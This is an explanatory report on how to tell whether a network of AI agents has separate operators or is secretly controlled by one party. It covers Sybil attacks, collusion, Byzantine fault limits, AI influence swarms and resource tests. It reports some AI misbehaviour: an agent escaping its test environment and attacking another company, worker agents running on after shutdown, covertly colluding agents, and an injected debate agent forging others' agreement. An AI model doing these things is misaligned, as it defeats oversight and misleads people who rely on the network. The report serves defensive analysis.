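# Telling whether a network of AI agents is distributed or secretly controlled by one party

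## What does it mean for a network of AI agents to be under one party's control?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that takes actions and exchanges messages with little human supervision. Agents write software, compare prices, answer customers and arrange travel, and they increasingly deal with other agents. They form a network when several of them can affect what the others do or know. Some networks belong openly to a single company, while others bring together agents from many companies and private users. But one person can run a thousand agents under different names, so people who consult such a network may be mistaken when they assume, as they usually do, that agents with different names, accounts and writing styles have different owners. Even agents that do have different owners may all depend on software that one firm can rewrite overnight.

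Suppose a hospital group wants to buy surgical gloves from a supplier it has never used. It posts the supplier's name on an online board where ten agents offer reviews. Each agent reads the supplier's accounts, delivery records and safety notices, then posts "approve" or "reject" with a few lines explaining why. The hospital group follows the majority of the reviews it receives.

Each reviewer appears under an *identity*, a lasting name, account or cryptographic key by which others recognise it. The agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and can instruct, change or stop it. The hospital group is a *relying party* because its decision depends on whether the ten agents have separate operators, but it can see only ten identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the same problem in file-sharing and storage networks. A computer with no physical information about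 remote machines can detect only their identities, and it needs some assurance that distinct identities belong to distinct parties.

*Common control* is the state in which one party can direct, alter or stop agents that appear separate. A party that has never used this power still holds it. Running many agents is not deceptive in itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, uses the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. It notes that coding assistants already start worker agents to handle parts of a job. One party's control becomes a problem when the agents look separate and somebody relies on that appearance.

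### The layers of control

An agent is an assembly of parts, and different parties may hold the parts. It helps to separate five layers.

The first kind of control is ownership. An agent's owner pays its bills, collects its fees and is responsible for the damage it does. Owning an agent is not quite the same as directing it, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists as separate threats an owner who disclaims responsibility for what an agent did and an agent that exceeds the authority its owner delegated.

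A party directs agents mostly through instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) models the operator as the party that sets the agent's objectives, tools and system prompt (the standing text that describes the agent's role to the model) and holds the account with the model's vendor. Whoever writes a reviewer agent's system prompt can add a line telling it to always approve one particular supplier.

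One party may also control the model and its updates. Many of the most capable agents do not run their own model, but send text to a vendor's computers and get text back. The vendor sees these calls, though not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world, and can slow, suspend or end the service. It can also replace the model with a new version, which may make every agent that calls it behave a little differently.

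The rest of the agent runs on a machine, often a rented one. The hosting company can switch it off, and can usually see and control what it does. This is because software at a lower level of a computer can normally fully see and control the programs above it, unless special hardware prevents this (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

Finally, a party can control a network without owning any of its agents if it holds the right keys. Software needs repairs, so somebody generally holds a password or cryptographic key that lets them install a new version, change the rules or shut the system down.

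The ten glove reviewers could fill in these layers in very different ways. Here are two.

| Layer | What its holder can do | Ten firms on one platform | One firm behind ten names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Take the profit and bear the liability | Ten firms | One firm |
| Instructions | Tell the reviewers what to favour | Ten firms, each for its own agent | One firm |
| Model and updates | Change how the reviewers reason, or cut them off | One vendor for eight agents, another for two | Four vendors |
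| Machines | Switch agents off, and usually read and alter them | One hosting company | Ten hosting companies in ten countries |
| Keys | Replace the agents' software or halt it | The platform's founder | One firm |

The one-firm network is far more distributed than the ten-firm network by number of hosting companies, but far less distributed by who writes the instructions. Lynham and Goodell (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Decentralization*, a study of the people who run blockchain computers. They give up on a single definition and recommend asking "decentralization of what?"

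The powers in the table differ in strength. The hosting company that serves all ten firms can switch off every reviewer in a minute, while rewriting their verdicts would take access to the running programs, some skill and a willingness to risk its business. But the host can sometimes change the decision without altering any review, by switching off only some of the reviewers. Suppose four reviewers are about to approve the glove supplier and six to reject it, and the host knows from experience which reviewers are strict. It takes three of the strict ones offline, claiming they need maintenance. The hospital group now receives four approvals and three rejections, and buys the gloves.

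From here on, a *distributed network* means one whose agents answer to several parties, none of which can direct the whole network. The ten-firm network does not qualify because of the founder's key, even if the ten firms believe it does. The hosting company's case is more debatable because the answer depends on how much of each agent the company can alter.

### Five arrangements that look alike from outside

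Suppose that all ten reviewers approve the glove supplier within the hour, for broadly similar reasons. At least five arrangements could produce that scene.

One operator may hold all ten identities. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many, and it is named after a book about a woman with a diagnosis of multiple personalities. Douceur was writing about computers on a network. Language models have made the pose much more convincing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas that pursue one goal while varying their tone and content. Language models have also made the attack easier. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), on agents and blockchains, points out that methods of proving an account belongs to a unique human, such as biometric scans, do not carry over to agents, which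 anyone can duplicate with almost no effort. Inspecting the reviewers' credentials one at a time does not help much either, because every identity in such a swarm may be valid on its own, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* explains.

The ten operators may instead be real and have made a deal with one another. *Collusion* is secret coordination among parties that really are separate. Reid and colleagues use the word more broadly, and distinguish open communication about strategy, covert signals inside innocent-looking messages, and "tacit" collusion, where agents converge simply by watching one another. Calling this last kind collusion is a loose use of the word, since the agents need not have agreed to anything. Unlike a single operator with ten names, colluders can fall out with one another. Any of the ten firms might refuse to cooperate, talk to a journalist or hold out for a larger share.

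Ten honest firms that have never exchanged a message may also have bought their model from the same vendor. If that model misreads a certain kind of safety notice, all ten reviewers will misread it. Reid and colleagues call this condition "model monoculture". The vendor has not directed any of the reviewers and may never have heard of the glove supplier. How many votes such reviewers should count as is a separate question.

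A fourth possibility is a real network with a hidden override. For example, ten firms might run ten agents that each reach their own verdicts until the founder uses an update key to override them. Allen and colleagues repeat a cryptocurrency phrase for projects of this general kind, "decentralized in name only". An unused override leaves no mark on the reviews, so years of varied and honest disagreement do not rule one out. An investigator who finds the key has established common control, but one who finds nothing cannot tell whether there is no key or it is well hidden. The same asymmetry runs through the whole subject.

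Finally, one firm may own all ten agents without having told them to agree. Agents that read each other's output can settle on shared habits and even shared aims that no one wrote down, which Reid and colleagues call "emergent collective agency". Schroeder and colleagues think the boundary will be hard to draw in practice, because a swarm may adapt locally and check in with a central node only occasionally. A single agent can also act without its owner's knowledge. Chocron and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered its side of the incident by noticing odd activity in its own evaluation. For the hospital group, ten agents whose owner isn't paying attention are still under common control, provided that the owner could step in. Owners can sometimes lose that ability.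 Reid and colleagues describe worker agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

The distinctions matter because the cases need different remedies. Having each firm prove its legal existence would expose the single operator but not the colluders. Running the reviewers on several models would reduce shared blind spots but would not address the founder's key.

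### Two parties or two opinions

*Distinctness* and *independence* are easy to confuse. Two identities are distinct if they belong to two different parties. Two agents are independent if one's errors or choices do not predict the other's beyond what the shared task explains.

Douceur wrote that most earlier research on electronic identity dealt with persistence and unforgeability and paid little attention to distinctness. A digital signature can show that the reviewer posting as number four today is the same one who posted as number four last week, but not that reviewers four and five are different parties.

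Independence has a simple statistical form. Take a batch of suppliers that are about equally hard to judge, and suppose that reviewers A and B each get 10% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, then

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

and the two should go wrong together on about one supplier in a hundred. If instead they go wrong together on eight in a hundred, then whenever A is mistaken there is an 80% chance that B is too. The condition about equal difficulty is there because a really well-disguised fraud would fool everyone, and that says nothing about a link between the reviewers.

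Neither property implies the other. Ten firms that use the same model are distinct, but their errors may be far from independent. A single firm could give its ten reviewers different models and different data, forbid them to communicate, and get errors that are very nearly independent. Such a firm might serve the hospital group well for years, but the group would still be trusting one party, which could change all ten reviewers' instructions tomorrow. Independence describes how agents have behaved, whereas control is about who could change that behaviour. People who count opinions generally want agents that are both distinct and independent. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgements, as Schroeder and colleagues stress, and an operator who controls the whole crowd could end that independence at any time.

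### Many machines, few controllers

Sources use "distributed" and "decentralized" in different ways. In everyday computing, "distributed" often means only that the parts of a system run on several machines. The international standard on blockchain terms, which Lynham and Goodell quote, reserves "decentralized" for a distributed system in which control is also spread among the participating people or organisations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) associates "distributed" with cooperative teams of agents that someone designed for a task, and "decentralized" with agents whose objectives may compete. One firm's ten glove reviewers, working as a team, would be a distributed system in that paper's sense, but not in this report's, because one party directs them all. This report uses "decentralised" only where a source does.

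The number and location of the machines in a network are a poor guide to how many parties control it. An agent is a running copy of a program, and many copies of the same specification can run at once, each with its own memory of events and each behaving as a separate participant. One person can rent servers in ten countries to run them.

Blockchains had this problem before AI agents did. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single party is supposed to control. Computers called "validators" maintain it by checking new entries and voting on them. Lynham and Goodell interviewed seven people who run validators and collected 35 survey responses, 14 of them partial, mainly from a family of linked blockchains called Cosmos. Asked what "decentralization theatre" meant, one survey respondent described a set of validators that is "effectively controlled by a single entity". An interviewee said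 that one group could be running ten validators under different names and that "there's not really a good way to suss that out". Another described Thorchain, where each node gets one vote and operators simply run several nodes. That interviewee hesitated to call this a Sybil attack because everybody involved knows about it.

Other answers concerned where the machines are hosted. One operator recalled blockchains that stopped because too many of their validators were in a data centre that went down. Another guessed that "theatre" might describe a network that scores well on the usual measure of how widely voting power is spread, even though 70% of that power runs on a single hosting provider.

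These opinions come from a small group of volunteers and concern programs that follow much stricter rules than AI agents do, and they don't show how common the practices are. But operators are well placed to know how the trick works, and they described a form of influence that the five layers don't fully cover. Many blockchains have a foundation that looks after the project and holds a large stock of its tokens. The foundation can assign voting weight, and the income that goes with it, to validators of its choice. Asked how often this support decides whether running a validator is profitable, 38% of respondents said "always", and 76% said "always" or "usually". One interviewee asked, "Can you be independent?" Such a foundation doesn't own the validators or write their instructions, and it may not hold any keys to their machines. A glove manufacturer that paid most of the fees of seven of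 the ten reviewers would be in a similar position.

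## Who relies on the answer, and what do they lose if it is wrong?

The hospital group asked ten reviewers about the glove supplier because it expected the others to outvote any reviewer that made a mistake. Other relying parties may want separate operators to keep a service working when part of it breaks, to prevent any one party from learning a secret, or to learn what the public actually thinks. The number of identities a hidden operator needs to do damage depends on the use, so the same operator can be harmless to one relying party and ruinous to another.

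### Counting votes

Suppose the group consults five reviewers, which rules out ties, and each misjudges one supplier in ten. If their errors are independent, the majority goes wrong only when at least three of them err on the same supplier:

P(wrong majority) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three reviewers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. So a panel of five independent reviewers is wrong 0.86% of the time, or about once in 117 suppliers, even though each member is wrong once in ten. If all five names belong to one agent, the five verdicts are right or wrong together, so the group gets one opinion instead of the five it paid for, and the panel is wrong 10% of the time.

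That is the loss if the owner is honest, but an owner with a stake in the glove supplier can choose the answer. The table shows what happens as one party controls more of the five reviewers, if the others stay honest and independent.

| Places one party holds | Wrong majority if it runs one honest agent under every name | Wrong majority if it wants the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 5.2% |
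| 2 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 100% |

If two of the five reviewers are hostile, one mistake by any of the three honest reviewers produces a wrong majority. If each honest reviewer independently errs 10% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Common control also makes the group overconfident. Suppose good and bad suppliers are equally common, and reviewers mistake one for the other 10% of the time. After five independent approvals, the chance that the supplier is bad is about 1 in 59,000. If one agent gave all five approvals, the chance is still 1 in 10. All these figures assume that separate reviewers make fully independent errors, which may not be true of agents that share a model.

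Reputation scores can be manipulated in the same way. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. A stranger who looks up the fourth sees good reports from what appear to be three separate customers.

### Surviving faulty members

Some networks have to agree on one version of events even when some members break down or cheat. For example, ten agents might keep a shared record of who has bought which pallet of gloves, and two hospitals might want the last pallet. A faulty agent might crash, or it might tell some agents that hospital A paid first and others that hospital B did. Computer scientists call faults *Byzantine* when the faulty member can behave in any way, including lying. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) restates the classic rule that a network of n members can tolerate f Byzantine faults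 only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

Up to f of the n members may never reply, so the rest must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. If everyone in the overlap could be a liar, the liars could tell one group one thing and the other group the opposite, and the network would record two contradictory decisions. To guarantee an honest member in the overlap, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

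A network of ten therefore tolerates three faulty members, and a decision takes seven matching votes. If one party holds four of the ten seats, it can tell three of the six honest members that hospital A paid first, and vote that way in front of them. Those three count seven votes, their own and the party's four, and confirm the sale to A. The party tells the other three honest members that hospital B paid first, and they confirm the sale to B in the same way. Both hospitals then own the same pallet. A party with three seats can't do this, because the most even split of the seven honest members is four to three, and only the group of four reaches seven votes with the party's three. The party with four seats can also block any decision by not voting, since only six votes remain.

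The network can withstand three faults, which its designers probably pictured as unrelated mishaps. It loses all protection at once when a single owner controls a fourth agent, even if that owner has behaved perfectly for years.

The rule also assumes that honest members follow a fixed procedure. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that the classical theory of Byzantine faults was never meant for agents that converse in ordinary language. Such agents can talk one another out of correct answers.

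Cui and Du tested how easily this happens in a *multi-agent debate*, where several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In their main experiment, which used four agents running two different models, they planted instructions in material that one agent read. That agent then gave a wrong answer and formatted its message to look as though two more agents had confidently reached the same answer. After three rounds, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set of questions about logical fallacies. The agents also wrote about three times as much text, much of it rechecking answers that had been right. The attack still worked when the controlled agent was one of six.

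One faulty member in four, or in six, is within the classic limit. But in the main experiment, the controlled agent invented two others, so the three honest agents seemed to be in a group of six, with half its members wrong. The controlled agent and its two inventions did not outnumber the honest agents, so honest agents must have abandoned correct answers. Reid and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which one persuasive adversary cut a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

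The exact figures deserve some caution because Cui and Du's main accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth (26.67% is four out of fifteen), which suggests small sets of questions. Results also varied with the model. Agents that reason at length before answering stuck to their own conclusions more than conventional ones did, and the accuracy of a group of identical agents on logical fallacies fell only from 94% to 78%. The attack also relied on a format that let one agent write under other agents' names. Labelling each message with its true sender would stop that forgery, but not an attacker who registers three agents properly.

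### Splitting a secret

A hospital group might split the key to its patient records among five agents, so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. One common method hides the key in a curve. Take the parabola y = 7 + 2x + x², where 7 is the secret, and give each agent one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the heights are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points fix a parabola, so any three agents can trace the curve back to x = 0 and read off the 7. Through any two points, however, run endless parabolas that meet the axis at different heights. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares rule out no possible secret.)

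A party that secretly owns three of the five agents can read the key at any time. It can also lock everyone else out by deleting its three points, because the remaining two are not enough to rebuild the key.

This loss is the hardest in this section to notice. A bad verdict on gloves may become apparent when the gloves tear, but a party that rebuilds the key does so on its own machine, without sending a message, and its agents keep behaving as they should. Changing the key afterwards protects future records but not the ones the party has already copied.

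Drawing the holders by lot does not help much if anyone can register. Suppose ten honest agents volunteer and the group draws five names. A party that adds ten agents of its own has an even chance of getting at least three places. If it adds forty instead, the chance is about 95%.

### Judging what the public thinks

People also count voices informally, taking an opinion to be widespread when they see it from many strangers. When those strangers are really one operator's agents, Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026) call the result "synthetic consensus." They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that share goals, vary their wording, keep lasting identities and memories, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could push one story in communities that distrust each other, so that agreement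 appears to cross political lines, and could add likes to make the story look popular.

Software can also rely on the answer. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Its main audience seems to be the programs that gather text for training language models. A model trained on this text may treat one source as hundreds of independent ones.

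State-linked groups have begun to use AI agents to run networks of fake accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz of *The New York Times* reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026) that hundreds of agents had opened such networks on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. Their sources, US officials and security researchers, traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to the state and two Israeli ones to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in American cities, spread memes and anti-Republican views, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude.

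The network built its audience with few accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) repeats Meta's figures for what appears to be the same network: 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shut down an even smaller Iranian operation, built around seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

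One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, ran thousands of accounts that commented on the country's coming election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Netanyahu and others opposed him, so a reader who inferred from the disagreement that the accounts had different owners would have been wrong. IntelEye's co-founder called the campaign a safety experiment and conceded that the company should have told the platforms about it, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the *Times* story.

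It is unclear how much these campaigns change people's minds. Schroeder and colleagues state the harms conditionally. They note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Not every propagandist has switched to agents, either. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's study of X, estimates that China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase. The contractor concludes that the two countries are not widely using agents to create accounts.

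Effects are larger in simulations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 people in an online discussion, with opinions taken from real Reddit users. They added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority. After 50 rounds, the share opposed to capitalism was 35%, compared with 2% without the agents. The share opposed to feminism barely moved. On abortion, adding 40 agents had a detectable effect, but adding 5 or 20 did not. In a group of 50, however, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the opposing share from about 10% to 43%, so reach may matter more than the number of agents.

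Real people may be harder to persuade than these simulated ones, since language models tend to conform to their peers, as the debate experiment showed. He and colleagues also did not compare their 80 agents with 80 like-minded agents that had separate owners, so they measured the effect of 80 agents agreeing rather than the effect of common control. Common control matters because one operator can produce that agreement on demand.

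### Stopping an operation

A platform's security team needs to know whether removing one operator will stop the activity. Regulators and courts need to know who is liable for the damage. If they misjudge who controls the network, they may consider the problem solved after removing one of several operators, or spend months pursuing names that all belong to one firm.

Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, shows how misleading outward signs can be. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the campaign's activity on Meta's platforms suddenly stopped in late January 2026, then resumed in March with the same methods, now aimed at Hungary before an election. The organisations behind it had also started several smaller campaigns with different styles. Anyone counting campaigns would have overestimated the number of parties behind them,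 and in February the operation might have seemed to be over.

Sometimes the operator is working for someone else. Meta removed more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli influence-for-hire network, which Meta believes served several clients. Shutting down the contractor would interrupt all of its clients' campaigns, but each client could hire another contractor. Action against one client would leave the others' campaigns running.

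A network may also have no central operator to remove. Meta describes the Yahoo Boys, a criminal network based mainly in Nigeria, as held together by shared culture, coded language and step-by-step manuals for each kind of fraud. Two members who have never met can run nearly identical scams by following the same manual, so arresting one does not stop the other.

The party liable for AI agents may be unable to stop them. A vendor can cut off agents that call its model, but Frenkel and colleagues note that anyone can run an openly published model on private hardware, where no vendor can intervene. Reid and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself and obtains its own computing power. The organisation that first deployed it may remain answerable for what the copies do. Nobody has the authority to order a general shutdown on the open internet, and it is unclear what legal protection an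 operator would have if it halted a shared service to contain the damage.

### Mistaking separate parties for one

So far, the losses have come mainly from mistaking one party for several. Mistaking several parties for one also harms people, some of whom have done nothing wrong.

If two hundred tenants paste the same letter into a council's comment form, they look much like one operator with two hundred accounts. If the council counts the letters as one person's work, it disregards 199 people. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts and are hard to tell from a coordinated swarm. They also expect people to attack opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots. Reliable figures on wrongful bans of this kind are scarce. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the company's content removals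 was a mistake. That figure covers posts of every kind, not accounts that Meta mistook for a coordinated network, so it is at best a hint of how often such bans are wrong.

A relying party that mistakes independent agents for a single agent loses the redundancy it was trying to protect. If the hospital group wrongly decides that its five independent reviewers are one agent and keeps only one, its error rate rises from 0.86% to 10%. If the ten-member network wrongly merges four members into a single seat, the seven remaining seats can tolerate only two faults.

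It may also lose variety. In Cui and Du's tests without an attacker, four agents running two different models got 93.33% of the arithmetic problems right on average, a 56% improvement on four copies of one of those models. This probably overstates the value of variety, because the mixed group included a model built for reasoning, while the copies all ran the conventional model. Cui and Du acknowledge that earlier work found that mixing models helped little with mathematics.

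Which mistake is worse depends on what the relying party is protecting. If the group wrongly treats the five glove reviewers as one party, it still has at least one honest opinion, but if it fails to notice that a hostile party owns three of them, that party controls the decision. Someone splitting a secret can often reject a holder on suspicion alone and find another, while a platform that removes accounts on suspicion alone is silencing real people.

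An investigator can be right that one party is behind an operation and still blame the wrong party. A Russian operation that OpenAI shut down ran a sham Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, and The Straits Times reported that the operation used people who did not know whom they were working for. Meta traced another network, run from France and Spain, to foreign freelancers who were probably hiding the involvement of Russian clients. Checking the freelancers' identities would have confirmed that they were real people but would not have revealed the clients.

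## Can an outsider tell from the agents' messages alone?

One careful operator running all ten glove reviewers can produce the same messages that ten separate operators would have produced. If that happens, the hospital group cannot tell from the messages whether it is dealing with one operator or ten, even if it saves every verdict, explanation and answer to a follow-up question. Searching that record for shared phrases, repeated mistakes or suspicious agreement may well expose a careless operator.

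### One party playing every part

A reviewer's next message depends on its program, its instructions, the documents it has read, the conversation so far and some private randomness. Language models usually pick words partly by chance, so the same reviewer might phrase the same verdict differently another time. Ten firms could each run one reviewer, or one firm could run all ten programs, give each its own instructions, documents and random numbers, and pass messages between them.

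With one operator or ten, the same program writes the first post from the same material and with fresh random numbers, so any particular wording is equally probable in both arrangements. Another program, also the same in both, writes the second post after reading the first. The same reasoning applies to each later post, so every possible conversation has the same probability under one operator as under ten. Asking the reviewers questions doesn't help an outsider tell the arrangements apart, because the questions become part of the conversation and the same ten programs answer them.

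Now take any test that reads only the messages and sometimes raises a flag for common control. Both arrangements produce each conversation equally often, so

P(flag | one operator) = P(flag | ten operators).

Any test based on the messages flags honest ten-firm networks as often as it flags these careful operators, so a test that catches 90% of the operators also flags 90% of the honest networks. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under common control divided by its probability under separate control. Here it is exactly 1, so reading the messages should not change the hospital group's opinion. This reasoning is called the *simulation argument*.

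Cryptographers were already using this argument in 2005. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) studies parties who compute something together over a network where nobody can check who sent a message. An attacker can split the honest parties into groups, cut the groups off from one another, and run the whole procedure with each group while impersonating everyone outside it. The members of a group cannot detect this. An honest majority doesn't help, since the attacker can keep every group small. Barak and colleagues accept that no protocol can prevent this attack, and design theirs so that the attacker can do nothing worse.

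The same reasoning limits *permissionless* networks, which anyone can join without approval. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) gives a proof in which one of three computers must work out what order a general gave. An honest computer and an attacker's computer with equal resources report to it. The attacker runs the honest computer's program as if the general had given the opposite order. The receiving computer is equally likely to get any given series of messages whichever of the two is lying, so it can't be nearly always right in both cases. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) concludes that protocol designers need some notion of "resources", because otherwise one dishonest player can simulate as many honest ones as it likes.

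For language models, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a version of the argument in which one model plays every role in turn. The resulting conversations have the same distribution as those of separate agents that all use that model if tools always return the same result for the same input, the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' results, and any randomness is shared. In tests on seven benchmarks, from coding to travel planning, a single agent performed about as well as the group it replaced. Those tests compared scores rather than wording, so they are weaker evidence than the proof for the claim that the conversations match.

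A single operator can convincingly play ten reviewers that run on several different models by opening accounts with several vendors, though a single model can't. An operator can do this however complicated the network is. An appendix to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how to compile any set of communicating programs into one program with the same outward behaviour, and the extra computing needed grows only moderately (polynomially).

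### What the argument leaves open

The argument holds only if a single operator can imitate the network completely, which may be hard. If reviewer seven has read delivery records that only one hospital possesses, an operator without those records has to guess what they contain, and somebody who has them may notice a wrong guess. The operator also needs the ten programs, or programs that behave the same way.

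A careful operator can keep signs of common control out of its agents' messages, but real operators get lazy. If three reviewer agents quote a private file that only one firm could have had, their messages are good evidence of common control. No message could be equally good evidence of separate control, because a single operator could have had the agents write it.

Similar wording is a tempting clue, but it is easy to overrate. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, looks at a neighbouring question, whether two reports rest on separate evidence. Suppose two reviewers are each right 70% of the time, good and bad suppliers are equally common, and both reviewers approve. If the second simply copied the first, the chance that the supplier is good is still 70%. If they judged independently, it is

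0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The two approvals look the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the reports must give the same figure in each. That figure will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases.

Bara also tested a program that estimated the number of separate sources by grouping reports with similar explanations. The program mostly measured style. Changing how the reports presented their material shifted its average count by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.040, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other programs may do better, and Bara accepts that similarity can carry some information about common origin.

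The most important gap in the simulation argument is that it covers only the content of messages. Running ten programs takes processor time, memory and money, and a machine can't be in two places at once. An outsider who can observe when answers arrive, or make the agents use some of these resources to answer, has evidence that the argument doesn't cover.

### What testing resources can achieve

In 2002, Douceur worked out how much such limits can achieve in a network that has no trusted authority. He deliberately chose assumptions that favour the defenders. Everyone shares a broadcast network that delivers each message to all participants within a fixed time, and everyone can use ordinary cryptography. Honest parties present one identity each, while a dishonest party may present several. Real networks lose and delay messages, so a defence that fails in this model is unlikely to work in practice.

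Without an authority, a participant can test a new identity itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for the newcomer. A test requires a task that uses most of a weak machine's capacity, such as replying quickly, storing a large amount of data or solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proved four lemmas about how these methods can fail.

A party with ρ times the computing resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. A test of computing resources can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can manage without shutting that participant out, so the stronger party can pass it ρ times at once. Suppose there are 100 honest reviewers, the weakest with one processor, and a dishonest firm with fifty, so ρ = 50. The firm gets 50 names on a list of 150. Under the n ≥ 3f + 1 rule, a network of 150 can survive 49 faulty members, so this firm alone is enough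 to break it. Doubling the difficulty of the test would cut the firm to 25 names, but would exclude every reviewer with a single processor.

The firm is limited to fifty identities only if the network tests all identities at once. If the network tests applicants as they arrive, the firm can pass with fifty identities, free its processors and return with fifty more. At one round an hour, it would have 1,200 identities after a day. Someone with a single processor can do the same more slowly, and neither has an upper limit. Storage is a partial exception because the network can keep checking pieces of the stored data, but honest members must then give up most of their storage for as long as they belong. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about resources in general, that if a party can divide, transfer and reuse a resource, a fixed stock of it can support the same influence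 indefinitely.

Testing everybody simultaneously is difficult in a large network, so members might instead accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. If q is 20, the firm can use twenty of its fifty existing names to vouch for new ones, and can keep adding names without limit. If the network raises q to 60, the firm falls short, but a partner with twelve processors brings the total to 62 names, and together they can again add as many as they like. In general, a group of F dishonest parties can do this if F is at least q, or if their combined resources at least equal those of q + F minimal participants. The second condition includes the extra F because nobody can pass a fraction of a test, so each party may waste up to one participant's worth of resources.

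The honest members also have to coordinate their testing. Suppose each of the 100 honest members tests newcomers whenever it likes, a newcomer needs q = 20 vouchers, and the dishonest party has only one processor. Each day from Monday to Friday, that party introduces itself to a different group of twenty members under a new name, and the group accepts it. Each name then has twenty vouchers, so the whole network accepts all five. With |C| honest members, the party can get |C|/q names accepted this way, rounded down. Requiring 51 vouchers would stop this particular attack, because 100 members can't form two separate groups of 51.

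Multiplied identities reduce the number of dishonest parties that a network can survive. If it tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities, and each dishonest party can present g of them, Douceur calculates that it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty parties. For φ = 1/3 and g = 50, that is 1/150, or about 0.7%. (The formula is a little pessimistic, because false identities also enlarge the total. In the example, the dishonest firm is one party in 101, about 1%, and holds exactly a third of the names.)

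Resource tests can work if all participants have nearly equal resources, if they all test every identity at the same time, and if the network requires more members to vouch for an identity than it has faulty members. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Ten hospitals with similar computers might come close to meeting them if none could secretly rent a second machine.

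### When a price per identity is not really a price per identity

Many services skip the simultaneous test and simply require each account to have something that costs money, such as a phone number. This helps only if one phone number can't serve several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculate how much the defence loses when it can. If a resource costs K and supports m identities, and each identity has a further cost c of its own, then a defender who assumes separate resources overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

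(K + c) / (K/m + c).

They apply this to published prices from 2013 and 2014 for fake Google accounts. A SIM card cost as little as 14 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved "prove you are human" puzzle, which together cost 0.57 cents. A defender who assumed one SIM card per account would estimate the attacker's cost at 14.57 cents per account, but the attacker paid 3.37 cents, so the estimate was 4.3 times too high. With SIM cards at the top of the price range, 42 cents, the estimate was 1.6 times too high.

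Raising prices can make matters worse. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, people could also buy a single verification code for 14 cents. An honest newcomer would buy a code, while an attacker who wanted sixty accounts would buy twelve SIM cards and use each for five accounts. Adding a cent to the price of a code would have charged only the newcomer more. Limiting each phone number to three accounts would have raised the attacker's cost to 14 cents per account, the same as the newcomer's, without charging the newcomer any more.

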